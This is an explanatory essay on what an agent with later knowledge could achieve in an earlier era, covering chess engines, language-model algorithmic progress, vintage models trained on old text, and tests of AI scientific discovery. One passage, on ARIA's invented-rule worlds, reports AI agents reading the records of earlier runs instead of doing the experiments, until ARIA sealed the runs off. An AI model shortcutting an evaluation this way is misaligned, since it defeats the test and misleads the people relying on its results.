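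Elo ratings measure the strength of chess players and programs, and a player rated 100 points above an opponent should score about 64 percent against them. Hippke had Stockfish 8, one of the strongest chess programs, play 10,000 games against slower versions of itself and older programs. He varied how many positions it could examine and matched those numbers to the speeds of old processors. By this estimate, Stockfish 8 would have reached Kasparov's rating of 2,850 on a 486-DX4, a desktop processor that came out in 1994, three years before Deep Blue beat him.

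At most, better software was worth slightly more than ten years of hardware progress, or 100 to 1,000 times as much compute. The benefit was smaller on older machines. Hippke's explanation is that a very slow computer can't do much, whatever the algorithm.

The 1994 date is uncertain because Hippke estimated the old processors' speeds from general ratings of how many instructions they could execute. In *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, from July 2021, he used measurements of Stockfish running on old PCs. This moved the date to 1997, compared with about 2006 for the PC programs of the time. By this estimate, a good home computer would have matched Kasparov in the same year as the supercomputer Deep Blue.

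Hippke's figures could support an earlier date, though. In them, Stockfish 8 reaches Kasparov's level when it examines between 68,000 and 137,000 positions per move. A 75 MHz Pentium from 1995 examined 6,200 a second, so it would have needed 11 to 22 seconds per move, and tournament players had about three minutes. The figures also show why slow machines are such a handicap: halving the search does more harm when the search is already small. Halving it from 17.5 million positions per move lowered the program's rating by 14 points, while halving it from 8,500 lowered it by 335.

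In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* (2021), the AI researcher Paul Christiano offered a prize of up to $10,000 for a fuller test. He wanted to separate the progress due to better software, bigger computers, and software better suited to bigger computers. He proposed measuring how little compute a new program needs to beat an old one running on old hardware, and how much an old program needs to beat a new one running on new hardware. The first measurement is closer to a time traveller's advantage.

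In *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, Hippke matched Rebel 6, a strong program of the mid-1990s, against a current Stockfish on the same modern computer. Rebel 6 lost all 1,000 games. This shows that it was much weaker but not by how much, since published ratings implied only one draw in about 2,200 games.

A comparison over eight years was more informative. Stockfish 3, from 2013, needed 32 times as much compute to match Stockfish 13, from 2021, while good desktop processors had become only about eight times faster. Hippke credited software with 50 to 70 percent of the improvement over those years. In a later comment, he wrote that no fixed percentage is right, because extra compute helps less and less at higher levels of play. Software's share therefore grows with the length of the period.

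Whether hardware or software mattered more also depends on the target. Hippke's graphs suggest that with software from twenty years later, a team could have won the 1995 computer chess championship using about a fiftieth of the winner's compute. Later hardware would have provided more than 1,000 times as much compute, so by this measure hardware mattered more. But no realistic amount of hardware would have brought the 1995 program up to the standard of 2015. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022) examines chess, Go and several practical uses of computing, and attributes between 49 and 94 percent of the improvement to computing power, depending on the field.

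Some modern programs also contain the results of enormous amounts of earlier computation. One of Christiano's readers pointed out that the Go program KataGo can choose its moves using a trained neural network and hardly any search, and still outplay older programs running on large clusters. A 1990s computer with enough memory might be able to run such a network slowly, but it could not have trained one. An agent would therefore do far better to bring the trained parameters than the training method.

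### Why language models gained less on small computers

The largest reported multiplier is for language models. A 2024 analysis of hundreds of past models estimated that better algorithms made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. If that were true at every scale, an agent who took the methods of 2023 back to 2012 could have done as much training with one computer as others could with 22,000.

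In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) rebuilt older designs and compared them with modern ones to find out where the gain came from. They started with the LSTM, the standard design before the transformer appeared in 2017. An LSTM reads text one piece at a time and updates a memory as it goes, while a transformer can compare all the pieces of a passage directly. Gundlach and colleagues trained small models, with 1.6 to 29 million parameters, and measured how much compute each design needed to predict text equally well.

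Most individual improvements cut the compute needed by less than half. All the tested changes together, including the switch to the transformer, gave a 7.9-fold gain, although multiplying their separate effects predicted 21.7-fold. Earlier studies suggested another factor of 2 from using only part of a model for each piece of text, 3 from better data and 1.6 from better ways of dividing text into pieces. The total is

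7.9 × 2 × 3 × 1.6 ≈ 76,

which leaves a factor of about 290 unexplained.

Gundlach and colleagues then looked at how the transformer's advantage changed with the size of the training run. For both designs, they modelled the prediction error, above a floor that no model can go below, as

error = *A* × *C*^(−α),

where *C* is compute and a larger α means that extra compute helps more. They found α = 0.093 for the transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. Setting the two errors equal gives the compute an LSTM needs to match a transformer:

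LSTM compute ÷ transformer compute is proportional to *C*^(0.093/0.067 − 1) ≈ *C*^0.39,

where *C* is now the transformer's compute. Every tenfold increase in compute therefore multiplies the transformer's advantage by about 2.4. The measured advantage was 7.9-fold at an easy target and 29-fold at a harder one.

This kind of improvement is called scale-dependent. The table gives Gundlach and colleagues' estimate for training runs of 1.3 × 10²² operations, the level they use for 2023.

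| Change | Efficiency gain |
|---|---|
| LSTM to early transformer | 352-fold |
| Better balance between model size and amount of text | 3.7-fold |
| Other improvements included in the estimate | 2.6-fold |
| Total | About 3,360-fold |

The first two changes depend on scale and make up 88 percent of the total, measured logarithmically. The remaining difference from 22,000 is a factor of 6.5, which could come from better data, improvements the estimate leaves out, or errors in the extrapolation.

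Those errors could be large. Gundlach and colleagues did not train a giant LSTM, so they had to extend their curves across several orders of magnitude of compute. If the difference between the two values of α were 25 percent smaller or larger, the total could range from 485-fold to 35,860-fold, even with the curves fixed to match the results at small scale. Researchers have also spent years learning how to train large transformers, and an LSTM might do better with the same effort.

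The result at small scale doesn't rely on this extrapolation. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that algorithmic progress gives perhaps a 20-fold gain for a training run of 10¹⁶ operations, excluding the uncertain gains from data and the way text is divided. That is less than the 32-fold gain from ten years of Moore's law, the rule of thumb that the number of components on a chip doubles about every two years. LeCun's three-day run in 1989 used only about 6 × 10¹⁰ operations, judging by the size of his network. The transformer's advantage might disappear with so little computation, which would fit with Karpathy's failure to make one work.

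### Did growing computers shape the algorithms?

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, accept that algorithmic progress has mostly favoured large training runs, but suggest that researchers may have found large-scale methods because compute was growing. With small computers, they would have had little reason to look for methods that work only on large ones, and no way to test them. If compute had stopped growing, they might have found better methods for small computers instead. Economists call this directed technical change, meaning that inventors look for what will be useful in their circumstances.

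Cunningham and colleagues use two simple models to show what is at stake. If *A* is the quality of the algorithms and *T* is the training compute, the usual assumption is that

capability = *A* × *T*.

In an extreme version of scale dependence,

capability = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*.

Suppose *T* is 10 and *A* rises from 10 to 1,000. Capability rises from 100 to 10,000 in the first model but stays at 100 in the second, because the computer is too small to use the better algorithms. Directed technical change would still allow progress if researchers turned to algorithms suited to a *T* of 10.

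Some evidence suggests that people can find large speedups when they keep working towards a fixed target. Cunningham and colleagues report that better algorithms cut the time needed to train a model to the level of OpenAI's GPT-2 by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. But GPT-2's level is still far beyond anything a 1989 workstation could reach, so this doesn't show that similar speedups exist for much smaller models.

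The reply matters less for an agent with only hindsight than for one that could do new research. If researchers neglected small computers, the hindsight agent has fewer useful methods to bring, but the other agent might develop the missing ones.

### From multipliers to years

An efficiency multiplier becomes a number of years once we know how fast compute would have grown without the agent. If a new algorithm needs *m* times less compute, the old one can match it after compute has grown *m*-fold. If compute grows by a factor of *r* each year, that takes

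years = ln *m* ÷ ln *r*.

If compute doubles every two years, *r* is √2, and a 100-fold multiplier is worth 13.3 years. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute used to train notable AI models has grown 4.1-fold a year. At that rate, the same multiplier is worth 3.3 years.

| Multiplier | Where it comes from | Compute doubles every two years | Compute grows 4.1-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
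| 7.9 | Language models, measured at small scale | 6.0 years | 1.5 years |
| 50 | Chess, 1995 standard | 11.3 years | 2.8 years |
| 76 | Language models at small scale, with published estimates added | 12.5 years | 3.1 years |
| 100 | Round number | 13.3 years | 3.3 years |
| 3,360 | Language models at 2023 scale, extrapolated | 23.4 years | 5.8 years |
| 22,000 | Language models, as first reported | 28.9 years | 7.1 years |

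A laboratory that keeps spending the same amount and buys better computers as they appear roughly doubles its computing power every two years. Growth of 4.1-fold a year also includes rapidly rising budgets. An agent's knowledge therefore saves more years when nobody is spending much on the problem, because the old methods would take longer to catch up.

The rate for a particular task can differ from both. In Hippke's measurements, PCs examined about 127 times as many chess positions per second in 1999 as in 1989, a doubling roughly every 1.4 years. At that rate, a 100-fold advantage corresponds to about 9.5 years, close to the ten-year gap he found.

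The multiplier also has to match the scale of training at the time. Applying the 3,360-fold figure to 2012 would overestimate the gain, because nobody was then training language models with 10²² operations. The formula also assumes that the old algorithms would not have improved on their own, so it can overstate the gain. The 700-fold saving on GPT-2 is worth 19 years at the slower rate, but an agent who went from 2026 to 2019 could gain at most seven years.

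### GPT-2 in 2005 and a transformer from the 1970s

Dynomight's thought experiment about a one-sentence message relied on an estimate that the fastest computer of 2005 could have trained GPT-2 in about six weeks. That computer, IBM's BlueGene/L, could perform 2.8 × 10¹⁴ operations a second by November 2005, so GPT-2's 10²¹ operations would have taken

10²¹ ÷ (2.8 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 3.6 million seconds, or about 41 days.

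The arithmetic is right, but both inputs are uncertain. Dynomight gives four estimates of GPT-2's compute, from 1.9 × 10²⁰ to 2.5 × 10²¹ operations, which would take between 8 and 103 days. The calculation also assumes that the computer ran throughout at the speed it reached on a standard test. That test suits supercomputers well, and most real programs run more slowly. At a third of that speed, 41 days becomes about four months. Programmers would also have had to split the model across many nodes and keep them synchronised, because GPT-2's 1.5 billion parameters fill about six gigabytes and each of BlueGene/L's 65,536 nodes had half a gigabyte of memory.

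The objection that there was too little text in 2005 seems weaker. In 2006 Google released statistics on word sequences from about a trillion words of web pages, roughly a hundred times as much text as GPT-2 learned from. An agent would, however, have needed a different way to pick out good writing. OpenAI chose GPT-2's training text by following links that users of the website Reddit had approved of, and Reddit opened only in June 2005.

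The largest difficulty may be discovering the methods. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that transformers needed about 77 times less compute than LSTMs for the training runs of 2017. If researchers in 2005 had known how much compute to use but had only LSTMs, a 41-day training run on BlueGene/L would have taken more than eight years. They would also have needed many experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that a tenth of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went on final training runs. In the same proportions, a 41-day run would follow about a year of experiments on the same computer. An agent who remembered the full method could skip most of that year.

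BlueGene/L cost $290 million, so 41 days of its time was worth about $6.5 million, assuming a five-year useful life. The laboratory that owned it used it for nuclear weapons research, and in 2005 few AI researchers could have argued convincingly for that much computer time. Willison (2024) quotes Karpathy recalling that around 2011 progress seemed to depend mainly on better ideas, and that he would not have known what to do with a computer ten times bigger.

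A much smaller transformer could have run decades earlier. *ATTN/11*, by the programmer dbrll (2026), describes training one on a PDP-11/34A, a 1970s minicomputer with 32 kilobytes of memory. The model has 1,216 parameters, over a million times fewer than GPT-2, and its only task is to reverse a sequence of eight digits. It learned this in 350 training steps, which took five and a half minutes, and then reversed all ten test sequences correctly.

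The first version would have taken about six and a half hours on the same machine. Setting a separate learning rate (how far each step changes the parameters) for each part of the network cut the estimate to two and a half hours. The rest of the saving came from rewriting the program in the computer's low-level language, replacing decimal arithmetic with whole numbers, and looking up exponentials in a table instead of calculating them. dbrll left out Adam, one of the improvements that had helped Karpathy, because it would have tripled the memory needed for the parameters.

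So a modern method needed old-fashioned programming skills to be practical, and dbrll had a modern computer for testing the design and AI tools to help with the algorithms. An agent in the 1970s would have had to do that work by hand or on the minicomputer itself. The transformer would have arrived some 40 years early, but the agent would have struggled to convince anyone that it was useful, because a few lines of ordinary code could reverse eight digits almost instantly.

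## Capability without hindsight: models that know only the past

A programmer who runs a 2026 method on a 1970s minicomputer already knows that the method works. In the reverse experiment, researchers use a modern computer but give an AI system only what people knew at some past date, then see whether it can make the discoveries that followed. Success would show capability, because the system would have no hindsight to draw on.

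At an AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Google DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis proposed testing for general AI by training a language model on human knowledge up to 1911 and seeing whether it rediscovers general relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein completed in 1915. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026), a Chinese newspaper report on such experiments, describes the proposal.

A cutoff of 1906 would be a harder test than one of 1911. In 1907 Einstein had the idea that started general relativity, that the effects of gravity and acceleration are locally the same, and he published it in a review article. A model trained on a complete library of 1911 could read that article, but it would still have to find the mathematics of curved space and the right equations, which took Einstein until 1915.

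Five researchers published a fuller protocol, the Einstein Test, in May 2026. The developers hand over the system's design and training methods, and an expert committee picks a historical breakthrough and collects everything known before it. The testers describe the unsolved problems of the period without pointing out facts that only later proved important. Experts then act as research assistants and supply the result of any experiment the system requests that people at the time could have done. The system passes if its solution is formally equivalent to the historical one, or better.

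The rule about experiments brings physical prerequisites into the test. A system with the knowledge of 1790 might request an experiment on how a steady electric current affects a compass needle, but the experts would have to answer that nobody could yet produce such a current. The system could then suggest a way to produce one, but to do so it would have to invent the battery.

It also seems too strict to end the test if the system gives a wrong answer and asserts that it is right. Einstein would have failed the Einstein Test this way in 1913, two years before he found general relativity. He and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann published the wrong equations for gravity that year, having rejected nearly correct ones by mistake, and Einstein at first believed that only details remained.

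### Why a modern model can't just forget

Hiding the famous names from an existing model would be much cheaper than training a new one only on old texts. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) tried this with a 20-billion-parameter model. The model had to compare pairs of rival explanations, such as relativity and Hendrik Lorentz's ether theory, and pick the one that reinterpreted the evidence. It was right in 87 percent of 60 trials with the names visible, but in only 48 percent with every name replaced, slightly worse than guessing, so it had evidently been recognising the stories.

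Relativity was the exception, and the model picked it every time even without names, because the expression (1 − *v*²)^(−1/2) identifies it. So disguising the question doesn't work well for the discoveries people most want to test, and it is safer to train a new model only on old text.

### Models trained on old text

A vintage language model is trained only on text written before a chosen date. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) introduces one called TypewriterLM and compares it with four others. The table's fourth column gives the share of events before each model's cutoff that its chat version could describe and date correctly. The last column gives the score on easy school science questions, where guessing would get about 25 percent.

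| Model | Text | Parameters | Past events recalled | School science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimeCapsule | 1800–1875 | 1.2 billion | 0% | 30% |
| Mr. Chatterbox | 1837–1899 | 0.34 billion | 0.2% | 34% |
| GPT-1900 | To 1900 | 3.3 billion | 5.6% | 37% |
| TypewriterLM | 1700–1913 | 7.2 billion | 6.2% | 43% |
| talkie | To 1930 | 13 billion | 34.5% | 56% |
| Qwen3-4B (modern) | To 2025 | 4 billion | – | 77% |

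Michael Hla, an independent researcher, built GPT-1900 in a project he called Machina Mirabilis. It is the only one of the five models whose maker set out to test it on the major discoveries of modern physics. Hla described effects that physicists could already observe in 1900, such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, and asked the model to explain them. It once proposed that light breaks up into a large number of separate pulses, which is close to Einstein's 1905 idea of light quanta, but it did not develop the idea. Most of its attempts failed, and 张 reports that it was usually imitating the phrases of old books without understanding how the effects were related.

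Good imitations of period writing can be hard to tell from genuine examples. In *TimeCapsule*, Grigorian and Yaghoobian (2026) showed passages to two humanities scholars, who judged about 40 percent of the genuine Victorian ones to be machine-written. The model described a computer as a "hypertrophied lung". A few striking sentences from a vintage model are therefore weak evidence that it has understood anything.

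The best-documented of these models is talkie, which Levine, Duvenaud and Radford trained on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) from English books, newspapers, journals, patents and court cases (*Introducing talkie*, 2026). They also trained a twin on modern web pages, using the same design and amount of compute. The twin did better on standard tests, but removing questions that made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap. The two models performed similarly on basic language and number tasks.

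Levine and colleagues then gave vintage models a few example programs in Python, a modern programming language, and asked for new ones, allowing a hundred tries at each problem. Every correct answer was either a single simple line or a small change to one of the examples. In the best case, talkie was given a cipher program that shifts each letter forward by five places, and it wrote the program that decodes the message by changing a plus sign to a minus sign. This suggests some grasp of what it means to undo an operation, in a language that did not exist for another 60 years, but it falls far short of inventing programming.

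The usual rule of thumb for training compute is

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens,

which for talkie gives 6 × (1.3 × 10¹⁰) × (2.6 × 10¹¹) ≈ 2 × 10²². That is only about 20 times as much as GPT-2 needed. Levine and colleagues planned to go further, and estimated that they could collect well over a trillion tokens of old text, enough for a model like the original ChatGPT of 2022. An earlier cutoff would leave less. Unless developers learn to train strong models on much less text, the supply of old writing will keep vintage models years behind the strongest systems.

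The model talkie has learned how people of its period wrote, but it often can't produce the facts they knew. *Chronologic*, published in September 2026, tested how well models represent the past. In its knowledge category, talkie's chat version scored 22.6, far below the 98.2 of Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash. But when the test only measured which of several answers a model rated most probable, talkie's base version came first in every category.

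TypewriterLM's training data is also poorly suited to physics. Nearly 98 percent of its 54 billion tokens come from books in Harvard's library, and only 0.13 percent from Royal Society papers. All its sources are in English, although Einstein and Planck published mainly in German. A fair version of Hassabis's test would need sources in other languages too. Vintage models are beginning to appear in other languages, such as the classical Chinese *Lüshi-1840* (2026).

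### Leaks, bad scans and hints

Text from after the cutoff can get into a collection through a wrong date in a library catalogue or a modern introduction to an old book. An early version of talkie, which was meant to have no information from after 1930, named Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and listed some of his laws. The full version still has a little information about the Second World War and the division of Germany. When TypewriterLM produced information about the American Civil Rights Act of 1964, Luo and colleagues traced the leak to a publication that had begun before 1913 and continued long afterwards, but whose volumes were all catalogued under the date of the first.

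Such leaks look rare. Luo and colleagues asked talkie about 1,025 events after its cutoff, and even on their more generous scoring it showed knowledge of only 0.9 percent of them, compared with 53 percent of earlier events. But a test of discovery covers one famous result, which a single misdated textbook could contain. Suppose a model has a 1 percent chance of working out a theory and a 5 percent chance of having seen it in training. If the model states the theory, training is about five times as likely an explanation as discovery. Anyone who reports a success will need to search the training text for the answer and for later works that assume it.

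Errors in scanned text, by contrast, make a model look less capable than it could be. Software has to turn pictures of old pages into text, and it often garbles the words. In experiments by Levine and colleagues, models trained on ordinary scans learned only 30 percent as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions of the same texts. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70 percent. Equations probably suffer more than prose, which would matter a great deal for physics. Newer AI scanning systems make fewer mistakes, but Levine and colleagues found that they tend to insert modern facts, which can leak later knowledge into the training data.

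Modern knowledge can also leak in when a model is taught to hold a conversation. Levine and colleagues built talkie's first conversational training examples from etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopaedias of the period. They then used Claude, a modern model, to judge its answers, and an earlier version of talkie picked up the modern habit of answering in numbered lists. Luo and colleagues were stricter, allowing practice answers to contain only words from the historical source passage and a short list of words like "the".

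Hints in the questions are harder to avoid, because the tester already knows which discoveries followed. In 1900 the photoelectric effect was one of many oddities in physics, and nothing marked it as the one that would overturn the theory of light. Hla's question singled it out for the model, which was part of making the discovery. He also gave the model the thought experiment about a lift that had led Einstein towards general relativity, and coming up with it may have been the hardest part of that discovery. Hints and leaks can only help the model, so its failures are stronger evidence than they would be in a strict test. But they are evidence only about a model with 3.3 billion parameters that barely beat guessing on school science.

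### Zahavy's missing jump

In *LLMs can't jump*, Tom Zahavy (2026), a researcher at Google DeepMind, argues that a larger model of the same type would fail too. He distinguishes between induction, which finds a general rule in many examples; deduction, which works out what follows from given rules; and abduction, which proposes an explanation for something surprising. He accepts that language models are good at induction and improving quickly at deduction. He thinks a modern model could plausibly derive general relativity if it were given Einstein's assumptions, but he calls such models "structurally incapable" of coming up with those assumptions.

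His main evidence is how little data Einstein had. Experiments had confirmed to about one part in a billion that all bodies fall at the same rate, as Newton's theory assumed. The one known anomaly was in Mercury's orbit, which turned by 43 seconds of arc a century more than the theory predicted. That is less than a ten-millionth of the angle Mercury travels in a century, and astronomers had attributed it to an undiscovered planet. A program that learns by reducing its prediction errors would have had almost no error to reduce. If it had tried to remove the error that remained, adding a planet would have been a much simpler change than curving space.

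Einstein instead imagined a physicist in a closed box that accelerates through empty space. Objects the physicist lets go of seem to fall, just as they do on Earth, so Einstein concluded that gravity and acceleration were the same thing. Zahavy believes that this step relied on remembering how weight and falling feel, and that a system that has only read about them has no such memory. He suggests giving AI systems simulated worlds in which they can act, for example by cutting a lift's cable to see what happens.

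The argument from scarce data is weaker than it looks, partly because Zahavy concedes that a modern AI could plausibly find the kind of contradiction Einstein began with. Einstein's was a conflict between two theories. Newton's gravity acted instantly across any distance, while the new physics of electricity and magnetism worked through fields. Zahavy compares finding such a conflict in the scientific literature to finding a bug in a program. So a system that looks for contradictions would have had somewhere to start, even if one that only predicts measurements would not.

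Other discoveries began with data that clearly contradicted existing theory. *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* (2026), a reply to Zahavy, gives the example of Max Planck in 1900. Classical physics implied that a hot body should give off unlimited energy at short wavelengths, and measurements showed that it doesn't. The paper argues that theorists can correct a theory to fit a small discrepancy, but an infinite one forces them to find new assumptions. General relativity may therefore be an unusually hard case, and a model that fails to find it might still find quantum theory.

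Zahavy's claim about bodily experience remains untested. Hla's model failed even when given a description of the lift, but it also failed at nearly everything else, so we can't tell whether the cause was a lack of bodily experience or general weakness. A better experiment would compare two equally capable models, one of which had practised in a simulated world.

Some evidence supports the broader worry that accurate predictions need not lead to a theory. Sendhil Mullainathan, a computer scientist at MIT, and colleagues trained a model on the motions of many imaginary planetary systems that all obeyed Newton's laws. The model learned something useful, but it did not find the law of gravity and produced a different, incorrect law for each system. However, it was trained only on orbits. A system that can also read, calculate and check whether its laws are consistent with one another has more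 ways to detect the problem.

### Answers that nobody had

Researchers cannot use the vintage test on the strongest models, because those models were trained on modern text. They can still test them without hindsight by giving them unsolved problems. Since nobody knows the answers yet, a misdated book in the training data cannot contain them and testers cannot hint at them.

AI systems have passed this test repeatedly in mathematics. In May 2026 one disproved a conjecture mathematician Paul Erdős proposed some 80 years earlier. In October OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI published the proof with a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. In November AI systems helped produce a computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture tied to the distribution of prime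 numbers. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) notes that human researchers still choose the problems and supply the first strategies.

These results are much better evidence of capability than anything a vintage model has done. Zahavy limits his argument about bodily experience to the physical sciences, so they don't directly refute it. But he also maintains that mathematics needs some jump of its own, and the Erdős result counts against the idea that language models can only work within concepts they are given. Mullainathan called it a genuine conceptual advance because the AI introduced small new abstractions. He added that, unlike Einstein, the AI was combining ideas already in the mathematical literature. An equally capable system with only the mathematics of 1911 would have had far fewer ideas to combine.

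Proving a conjecture differs from finding a physical theory. Somebody has already stated the conjecture precisely and thought it worth proving, and the axioms are fixed. A wrong attempt uses only computing time, and a program like Lean can reject it at once, so a system can make thousands of attempts and learn from each. In physics, someone first has to decide which facts need explaining, and then several theories may explain them equally well.

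In 1887, Albert Michelson and Edward Morley found no sign that the Earth moves through the ether, the substance that was supposed to carry light. As Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* recounts, Lorentz kept the ether and proposed that objects shrink slightly as they move through it, just enough to hide the effect. Einstein's special relativity explained the same result without the ether. A proof checker could have confirmed the algebra of both theories, but that would not have shown which to choose. Choosing between theories can also take new observations, which take time. In 1919, four years after Einstein finished general relativity, astronomers first measured the bending of starlight that it predicts.

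AI has begun to produce new results in physics, mostly ones that resemble mathematics. Anthropic's *LLMs Conjecture, Prove, and Challenge* (2026) describes one about gluons, the particles that hold quarks together. Physicists had long assumed that certain gluon interactions had zero probability in the simplest approximation. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 conjectured a formula showing that the probability is not zero in one special arrangement, and another OpenAI model proved it. The result was new but followed from an existing theory.

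Such systems are probably not limited by a lack of skill in physics. Yale researchers and colleagues checked 250 answers that physics tests had marked wrong and found that the model had made a physics mistake in only 12, according to The News International's *Is AI ready to rewrite our understanding of physics?* (2026). The best scores reached 94 percent once the faulty questions were corrected.

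In the autumn a Stanford physicist, Venkatesa Chandrasekaran, used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to work on a quantum theory of gravity, which physicists have sought for decades. AIAIAI.FYI's *Science* reports that the calculation gives a finite answer and reproduces a known correction to the entropy of black holes. Agreement with an earlier calculation is a useful check, but no experiment has tested the theory yet. Even if it is right, physicists may need years and new instruments to confirm it.

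### Worlds with invented rules

A third way to remove hindsight is to simulate a world with invented laws of nature. Even the strongest models can then take part, because nothing they have read describes that world. The simulation also returns the result of every experiment immediately.

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder, built five such worlds, for chemistry, ecology, genetics, physics, and cause and effect. Each had about five rules, which would make familiar experiments come out quite differently than on Earth. ARIA has kept the details secret to keep them out of later models' training text. ARIA's *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (June 2026) describes an agent called Albert, which divides the work between copies of a language model. One copy explores, another proposes several hypotheses with experiments to test them, a third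 picks the most useful, and a fourth runs the experiment with three to six simulated instruments. The cycle repeats until Albert submits a theory or 24 hours have passed.

With OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Albert found all five rules in the chemistry world and all but one in the cause-and-effect world. With Gemini 3.5 Flash, it found every cause-and-effect rule but only two in chemistry. In each of the other three worlds, it found no more than three rules with either model. In total, Albert found at most about 18 of roughly 25 rules with GPT-5.5 and at most about 16 with Gemini. Scores had risen sharply over the previous six months, and both companies have since released stronger models.

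ARIA's scoring was generous. It ran each model three times in each world and counted only the best run. If a model has a 30 percent chance of finding every rule in a single run, it has a 66 percent chance of doing so at least once in three. ARIA also did not penalise wrong rules, whereas a scientist who believes a wrong theory can lose years to it. The worlds were fully observable, and the instruments were relevant to the hidden rules. Michelson had to build an instrument that could detect the effect he was looking for.

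Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the view that language models can only repeat variations on what they have read. Albert had to think of rules that hold nowhere on Earth and choose experiments that would reveal them. But it could still use the scientific methods it had learned, such as varying one thing at a time, so it was more like a modern scientist on an alien planet than a natural philosopher of 1600.

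In ARIA's early runs, some agents could see the records of previous attempts and tried to read them instead of doing the experiments. This was a sensible way to find the rules, but it would have given the agents hindsight, so ARIA closed the leak by sealing off each run from the others.

*Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) proposes two tests, one using invented worlds and the other using historical cutoffs. If AI systems could pass either test but still produced no comparable theory of the real world, the reason might be that few simple, testable theories remain. That doubt does not arise for a system whose knowledge stops in 1911, because we know there was at least one great theory left to find.

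## What the exercise can and cannot show about a future advanced AI

Anyone who uses the hindsight agent to estimate the effects of advanced AI is reasoning by analogy. Written out, the argument runs:

1. An agent with later knowledge would advance an earlier era's technology by a certain amount in a certain time.
2. A future AI system would stand to present-day society as that agent stands to its host society.
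3. So the system would advance our technology by about the same amount in the same time.

The first premise doesn't give one figure for how much later knowledge would help, because that varies with the technique and the hardware. In chess, better software gave as much improvement as about ten years of hardware progress, but a transformer would have been nearly useless on a 1970s minicomputer. A gain measured in one era also may not carry over to another, since later training methods help small computers much less than large ones.

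The deeper problem with the second premise is that it assumes much of what we wanted to find out. Wang's proposal, for instance, requires somebody to decide how many years to send the superior intelligence back, and choosing 30 years amounts to assuming that the AI is 30 years ahead of us. The agent also gets its lead from hindsight, while the AI would have to get its lead from capability, so the exercise overstates what an AI could do in some ways and understates it in others.

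### Why the exercise overstates the gain

A hindsight agent knows the results of experiments it never ran. Suppose that 1,000 materials might work as a lamp filament, only one does, and each takes a day to test. Someone who tests them in random order needs about 500 days on average. A system clever enough to rule out nine in ten by theory needs about 50, and the agent needs one. Ruling out nine in ten makes a long search about ten times shorter, however many candidates there are, but the agent doesn't have to search at all. The more trial and error a discovery took, the more the agent's success exaggerates what a clever system could have done.

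The agent also knows which lines of research were dead ends. Between 1946 and 1961 the United States spent about a billion dollars on nuclear-powered aircraft, and none ever flew on nuclear power. An agent sent back to 1946 would have told the engineers to work on something else. A future system would not know in advance which research in the 2030s would be a dead end.

The inventions we choose for the agent to introduce are also all ones that we know worked. A forecaster in 1946 might well have listed the nuclear aeroplane, which never entered service, alongside the jet airliner. Some technologies that people now expect from AI may likewise turn out to be impossible or not worth building, and the exercise cannot show how many.

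Knowing the answer can also make a discovery look easier than it was, which is the hindsight bias that Mokyr warns of. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff tested this in 1975, in a paper reprinted as Fischhoff (2003), *Hindsight ≠ foresight*. Students in Israel read short descriptions of unfamiliar events, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, and estimated the probability of four possible outcomes. Some students got only the description, while others were also told that one of the four outcomes had happened, whether or not it really had.

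In all 24 comparisons, students who read that an outcome had happened gave it a higher probability than those who did not. The probability rose by 10.8 percentage points on average, and the odds roughly doubled. For a British victory, the estimate rose from 34 to 57 percent. Students who thought the British had won also gave much more weight to a remark that British officers had learned caution than students who thought the Gurkhas had won did. When Fischhoff asked another group to answer as if they did not know the outcome, they still overestimated what they would have known.

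Attempts to repeat the work have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists one study of 890 people that found the effect and two later studies that did not. If the bias is real, someone who knows that ether works as an anaesthetic will overrate the chance that a bright surgeon of 1746 would have tried it.

### Why the exercise understates the gain

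A hindsight agent could need decades to train enough skilled helpers. An AI company with enough computers could start 10,000 copies of a trained system on the same day, each with everything the original had learned, and could run them faster than humans can think. The copies would still need people or robots for physical work.

A future advanced AI would also start with modern industry. The agent in the year 1000 spends much of its time raising more food, scraping metal plates flat and correcting errors in a lead screw. A system today could order an accurate screw from a catalogue and send drawings to a factory on another continent in seconds.

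The agent will also run out of discoveries to remember. A system that can make new discoveries doesn't have this limit, although they may get harder to make. Cunningham and colleagues note that steady progress in industries from agriculture to semiconductors has required more and more research effort.

Finally, a future system would enter a society that already pays for new technology and usually adopts it sooner than earlier societies did, though governments could still refuse it. In a 2025 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Ege Erdil, a researcher who studies AI and economic growth, pointed out that the world has refrained from human cloning. He thought it reasonable to put a 10 to 20 percent chance on worldwide regulation preventing explosive growth from AI, though he considered AI harder to stop than cloning.

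### Which differences researchers can measure

Some of these differences are already open to measurement, while others will remain guesses until such a system exists.

| Difference between the agent and a future AI | Error in the exercise | What researchers can measure now |
|---|---|---|
| The agent knows experimental results | Overstates | How well models predict results before anyone runs the experiment |
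| The agent knows the dead ends | Overstates | How often projects chosen by AI fail |
| The AI can run many fast copies | Understates | Available computers, and the compute each copy uses |
| The AI starts with modern industry | Understates | How long factories take to build and supply parts |
| Customers already want new technology | Understates | Recent adoption lags |
| The AI can go beyond our later history | Understates | Very little, since nobody knows what remains to find |

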